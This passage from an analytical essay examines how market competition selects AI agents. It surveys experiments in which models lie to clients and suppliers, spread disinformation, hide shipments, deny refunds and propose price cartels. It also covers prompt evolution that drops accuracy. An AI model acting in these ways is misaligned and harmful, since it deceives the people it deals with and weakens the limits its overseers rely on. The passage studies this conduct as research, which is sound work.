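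Customers are less likely to pay for a search for failures that happen once in 100,000 tasks, or for an agent that refuses to mislead others on their behalf. With dye and vehicle tests, too, sellers kept a limit if buyers could see it and would pay for it. Scores on alignment tests may also have improved partly because models learned what the tests reward. Competition among developers may therefore make agents loyal to their customers while weakening the protection of everyone else.

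### Agents beside firms, armies and campaigns

Whoever sets the criteria, AI agents also differ from human institutions in how easily selection can change them.

| | Firms | Armies | Campaigns | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Partial | Partial | Partial | Can be exact |
| Time per round | Years | Often decades | Years | Minutes to months |
| Internal factions | Owners, managers, staff | Rival services, rulers | Donors, volunteers | Few or none |
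| Legal limits | Act on firms and staff | Often hard to enforce | Act on campaigns and staff | Act on developers and operators |
| Visibility of results | Regular accounts | Often poor until the end | A clear count with unclear causes | Quick for tests and sales |

Exact copying strengthens premise 4, that institutions can change in the direction competition rewards. A dye works that imitates a rival may copy its choir and miss the cause of its success. But an operator who copies an agent's prompt, memory and model also copies whatever made the agent succeed. The copy also tends to keep behaving like the original, which Winter's version of selection requires.

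Exact copying can protect a limit too. A developer that trains a model never to lie can put that model into every product, while a founder can't give every branch manager her conscience. The limit then lasts until an operator finds a way around it. Selection also can't act on identical copies, so somebody has to introduce variation. Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers often do this in large, deliberate steps and borrow from several earlier systems at once, whereas animals typically evolve through small inherited changes. Borrowing makes the process less Darwinian, but it also lets a profitable trick spread quickly.

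Speed makes small advantages matter more. North's growth advantage took 200 years to produce near-total dominance, but it would take less than four years if each round lasted a week. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) studies how passing on acquired improvements changes how fast AI populations adapt. Firms also keep what they learn, but a new agent can start with another agent's entire memory. Speed also helps people reverse a mistake, if they notice it and still control the copies.

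An AI sales agent has no internal factions, such as staff who might refuse an order, so it lacks a common obstacle to pursuing a single objective. Drexler points out that many AI systems combine dozens of models that are started for a single task and then shut down, so they may have no unified aim either. An operator could make one of those models check the others for dishonesty. The check lasts only if the operator values it, because one who selects for profit alone will remove a checker that reduces sales.

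The law also works differently for agents, because only a person or a company can be punished for an agent's fraud. That weakens deterrence if courts can't establish who was responsible for a lie that nobody ordered. But an operator can record everything an agent writes, and if someone reads those records, limits would be easier to enforce on agents than on human staff. Rana and Singh propose that regulators require developers to make agents that can be traced and switched off.

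Agents also produce far more results than campaigns ever do. Suppose one prompt makes a sale in 5% of conversations and another in 6%. After 100 conversations each, the worse prompt will be ahead about a third of the time. After 10,000 each, it will be ahead about one time in a thousand. A large operator can therefore find small advantages that a political consultant would never detect. But sales are easier to count than honesty, so if the better prompt works by exaggerating how long the dye lasts, the extra sales appear within days, while the complaints may arrive months later, after the operator has copied the prompt to every agent.

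## Experiments with AI agents under competitive pressure

The dispute between Hendrycks and his critics rests largely on analogies with dogs, airlines and antibiotics. Since 2024, researchers have also tested AI agents under competitive pressure. In some experiments, prompts that earn money spread through a population of agents while others disappear. In others, researchers retrain a model on its winning messages. Sometimes an agent is only following an instruction to win. If it lies for that reason, it may be dangerous, but its lying is not evidence that competition changes agents.

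### Twenty agents and a payment rule

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of 20 agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced the bankrupt one, using an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same model altered the prompts, following an instruction that didn't mention money, accuracy or length.

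One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. At the start, agents got 37% of the problems right and wrote about 310 tokens each. In either market, a typical agent therefore lost more than 200 units a round and lasted about five rounds.

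In a neutral version without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

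Accuracy rose in the neutral version even though nothing selected for it. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but the model may also tend to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewrites them. The neutral version's last round is therefore the fair baseline, and compared with it, fines raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and the token charge lowered it by 57 points. The extra tokens in the market with fines could also have appeared without selection.

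By the end, prompts in the market with fines included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. Prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version. The average agent in the market with token charges still wrote 160 tokens in the last round and so lost 60 units, which left room for further selection.

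### Why accuracy collapsed

The token market did not penalize correct answers, but accuracy fell along with token use because the two are *correlated traits*, meaning they change together because they share a cause. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps. A prompt that forbids writing saves money but also prevents the agent from doing this work. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral version, so it came from the model rather than the market.

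At the dye works, the warning that red dye fades disappeared because it reduced sales. A trait can also disappear without reducing sales if it is correlated with something the owner selects against. For example, if the owner keeps the prompts that lead to the cheapest conversations, a 30-word warning will probably disappear because the extra words add to the cost. An owner who had checked that honesty didn't hurt sales would have had no reason to expect this.

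Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents the market's payment rule, and gave them no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rule either. The population still adapted to it, much as Alchian's industry came to use fewer workers without any employer intending it. The population behaved as if it were minimizing tokens, but no part of it had that goal, and a safety test for selfish aims in one of these agents would have found none.

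This is the clearest experimental support for premise 4, but the market was extreme because it gave no reward for being right. Most customers would notice a calculator that is wrong nine times in ten. The researchers accept this and worry more about work that buyers can't or don't check. They also used only one model, tuned some settings in a pilot, and didn't let the agents trade or talk with each other.

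### Selection for generosity

An earlier experiment shows that selecting for wealth can also make agents more generous. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations.

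Everyone does best if every agent gives, but each agent is tempted to keep its resources and live off the others' donations. Donors could see how the recipient and the recipient's earlier partners had recently behaved, so they could refuse to give to agents who had given little. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the groups became richer over the generations in three of five runs. With GPT-4o, they became slightly poorer in all five. The three Claude groups that became richer had started by giving away at least 50% of their resources on average, while the other two had started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't develop in a group whose initial giving is below some threshold.

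The same reward therefore led to opposite behavior, depending on the model and on luck in the first generation. Selection may not fully explain this. The agents knew that their goal was to end up with the most resources and that the best half would survive, so they could plan. New Claude agents may also have tended to be more generous than the agents they learned from, regardless of which agents survived. The study had no neutral condition to rule this out. Pilgrim and colleagues set out to fill that gap in their own study.

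### Training on whatever wins

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

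They compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for misconduct. These are the results for text feedback:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** contests won against the original | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91% to 1.27% (up 40%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (up 14%) |
| **Elections:** contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% (up 27%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (up 26%) |
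| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% to 29.87% (up 12%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (up 8%) |
| **Social media:** contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% (up 189%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (down 29%) |
| Encouraging harmful behavior | 1.60% to 1.86% (up 16%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (up 40%) |

The relative increases look large partly because most of the starting rates were low. The 189% rise means about three more false posts in every hundred, which is still a lot for a company that publishes a million posts. Some of the falsehoods were small. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78, and one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The paper's abstract can mislead because it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

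The models had instructions to stay truthful, so the training weakened a limit on the means they could use. In Wiener's terms, the instruction worked as a preference rather than a constraint.

It is less clear that dishonesty caused the wins. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but hardly sold more. With the simpler training, its misrepresentation rose by 57%, and it won 50.1% of contests. Some of the increase may therefore come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of who picks the examples. Researchers could test this by training a model on randomly chosen messages, the equivalent of the neutral market above. Llama's posts won more often after training, even though they contained less disinformation. The two models' rates of disinformation started far apart and both ended near 5%, perhaps because the same audience judged both, but two models are too few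 to tell.

The audience in El and Zou's study could not look anything up and never learned from being fooled. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people and institutions adapt to systems that exploit them, so the gains from exploitation shrink after a system is released. El and Zou likewise suggest that real users might penalize invented claims. When they tried to train an OpenAI model in the same way, the company's service applied its own criteria and rejected the election material.

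### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt without retraining, by editing its prompt. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a client's contract. One client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder would need 21 days and $3,500, and the second 10 days and $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both conditions. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only the bidders' claims. GPT-4o also acts as an auditor, checking those claims against the bidders' true costs and abilities.

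The study used 50 such scenarios and six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a session, one bidder reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions. When nobody had mentioned deception, the models made false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

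The experiment can't establish the paper's claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Each agent revised its instructions only once, its opponent didn't revise at all, and there was no population in which honest bidders could have spread or died out. Lying was also close to universal from the start, so competition could not have made the agents much less honest.

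The win rates are also hard to interpret. The figures from before the revision come from contests in which each of the two bidders made one proposal and the client was instructed to pick one of them, yet together the bidders won at most 12% of the time. With one turn per session, the share of sessions containing a lie should also equal the share of turns containing one, but the paper reports lies in 94% of GPT-5's sessions and 64% of its turns.

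A smaller test suggests that advice alone only weakly limits deception. When advised to compete without lying, Gemini won every contest, but the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session. The agents' basic instructions in that test did permit deception. When the agents got no advice, Gemini's notes show it choosing to deceive in 80% of turns. That is much closer to an internal maximizer than the silent calculators were, because Gemini had a goal and chose lies it expected to advance that goal.

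### A year of vending machines

For almost two years, the company Andon Labs has tested successive AI models by having them run businesses as agents. Its first such test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Every model had some runs that failed, for example because the agent forgot its orders or misread the delivery schedule. *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. In its Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location.

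Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances for three models that ran machines both alone and against each other:

| | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Competition reduced the three models' balances by 12% to 27%. All three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for instance, took the prices it had really paid, reduced them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most customers' refund requests.

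Opus 5.5 invented those prices while running its machine alone. An agent with no rivals can still gain by deceiving a supplier, so the instruction to make as much money as possible was enough to prompt deception without competition. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 when running alone and never lied. It might have made more by lying, but its result counts against the idea that an agent has to drop its limits to come first.

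Price-fixing does require rivals. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The earlier dye market example shows why sellers are tempted to break such agreements. If both works agree to sell 3 units instead of 4, each earns €18 instead of €16. But if one secretly sells 4.5, it earns €20.25 and the other earns €13.50.

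Misconduct hasn't risen or fallen steadily from one Claude model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' misconduct, apart from some price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned, and that Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in its games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that a developer's choices can strengthen or weaken the limits on a model's misconduct between versions.

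Good conduct may lower an agent's earnings, but these results don't measure that effect. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 both earned less than earlier models that behaved worse. But Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 even when running its machine alone, where refusing to join cartels can't have reduced its earnings. Opus 4.8 also reasoned at much greater length, so it had to condense its memory more often, which may have affected its earnings.

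In late November 2026 the company began a test in which agents competed to make the most profit with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost about $200 each. Profit over three days is a poor measure of a new business because the surest way to score well is to spend almost nothing, and agents trained on such a ranking would learn not to start businesses at all.

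### Choosing among biased advisers

Competition can also protect people from agents that don't share their interests, at least in theory. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who consults several AI models, each with its own biases. The paper assumes that some weighted average of the models' interests is close to the user's. Any change that makes the user better off then raises that average, so at least one model must gain from it. If the models together are withholding useful information, at least one of them therefore has a reason to supply it.

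From this they prove that the user can do about as well as with a single perfectly aligned model. One version of the result applies when such a model could have taught the user the best choice. Another drops that condition but requires the user to test every model beforehand and then rely on the best one. A third covers users who choose imperfectly. In simulations where the assumption held, competition reliably helped the user. The assumption also looks plausible in some cases. When the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under up to 100 rewordings of a prompt, a weighted mix of the results matched the original far better than any single version.

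The result depends on the advisers' biases canceling out. Suppose a doctor can recommend drug A, worth 6 to the patient, drug B, worth 5, or rest, worth 7. One adviser is sponsored by the maker of A and values it at 10. The other is sponsored by the maker of B and values it at 9. Both value the other options correctly. Their average is 8 for A, 7 for B and 7 for rest, which preserves the true difference between the drugs but overvalues both relative to rest. No other weighting of the two advisers puts rest first, so the theorems don't guarantee that the doctor will learn to recommend it.

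Sellers' agents are likely to share this kind of bias, since they are all meant to get the customer to buy. The theorems also assume that the user knows how each model behaves, whereas El and Zou's audience saw only two messages. And the theorems' guarantees cover only the user, so other people can still be harmed if the user wants something like the lenient emissions tests that New York's drivers wanted.

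### How lasting the changes are

The first section described three signs of narrowing: fewer resources for other aims, weaker limits on means, and pursuit of a measure. All three appeared in the experiments, but in different parts of the system, which affects how easy they would be to reverse.

| What changed | Main sign of narrowing | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Population of prompts (Pilgrim and colleagues) | No effort on accuracy, which the market didn't reward | Change the payment rule or restore old prompts |
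| Model's parameters (El and Zou) | Weaker limit on lying, in pursuit of an audience's votes | Retrain the model or return to the original |
| Agent's own instructions (Ying and colleagues) | Weaker limit on lying, though it was already weak | Restore the old instructions |
| Nothing lasting (Andon Labs) | Lies and cartels, in pursuit of a bank balance | Change the prompt or the model |

The best test of whether the dye works' managers had changed their values was what they did when prices recovered. None of these experiments included a similar test. If the token market had started fining mistakes after round 25, most runs would have had only one founder's descendants left, many of them with instructions not to show their working. Those agents would have had to rediscover showing their working through random rewriting. A retrained model may be harder to correct in practice, because its new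 behavior carries over into every product that uses it, including those where nobody is competing.

### Whether capable models err more coherently

The argument about single objectives suggests that agents will become more consistent as they improve, even in their mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split a model's error into two parts:

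error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The *error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose an agent at the dye works should order 100 barrels:

| Agent's orders | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
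|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

An agent that always orders 120 might be pursuing the wrong goal, such as never running out, but one that orders 80 or 120 at random isn't pursuing any goal an observer could identify.

Hägele and colleagues found that in models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, mistakes became less coherent the longer the model reasoned or the more actions it took. Longer attempts at the same question were also markedly less coherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so differences in difficulty between questions don't fully explain the pattern.

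The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more coherent mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

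A model's errors can become more incoherent even as its total error falls. If its bias² falls from 60 to 10 and its variance from 40 to 20, its total error drops from 100 to 30, while its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 40% to 67%. Hägele and colleagues' findings can therefore be consistent with the progress on vending machines, where agents that once forgot their orders now run a business for a simulated year. The models in the study are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

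The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey measures only impressions, but the result fits the view of large firms as collections of partly conflicting goals.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they expect consistent errors to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Competition can create this condition, as when a market rewards votes or low prices instead of truth.

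Incoherent agents can also form a coherent system. When the researchers averaged several of a model's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. Selection can have a similar effect on a population. Individual agents in the token market varied a good deal, but in all ten runs the population ended up less accurate than in any run of the market with fines.
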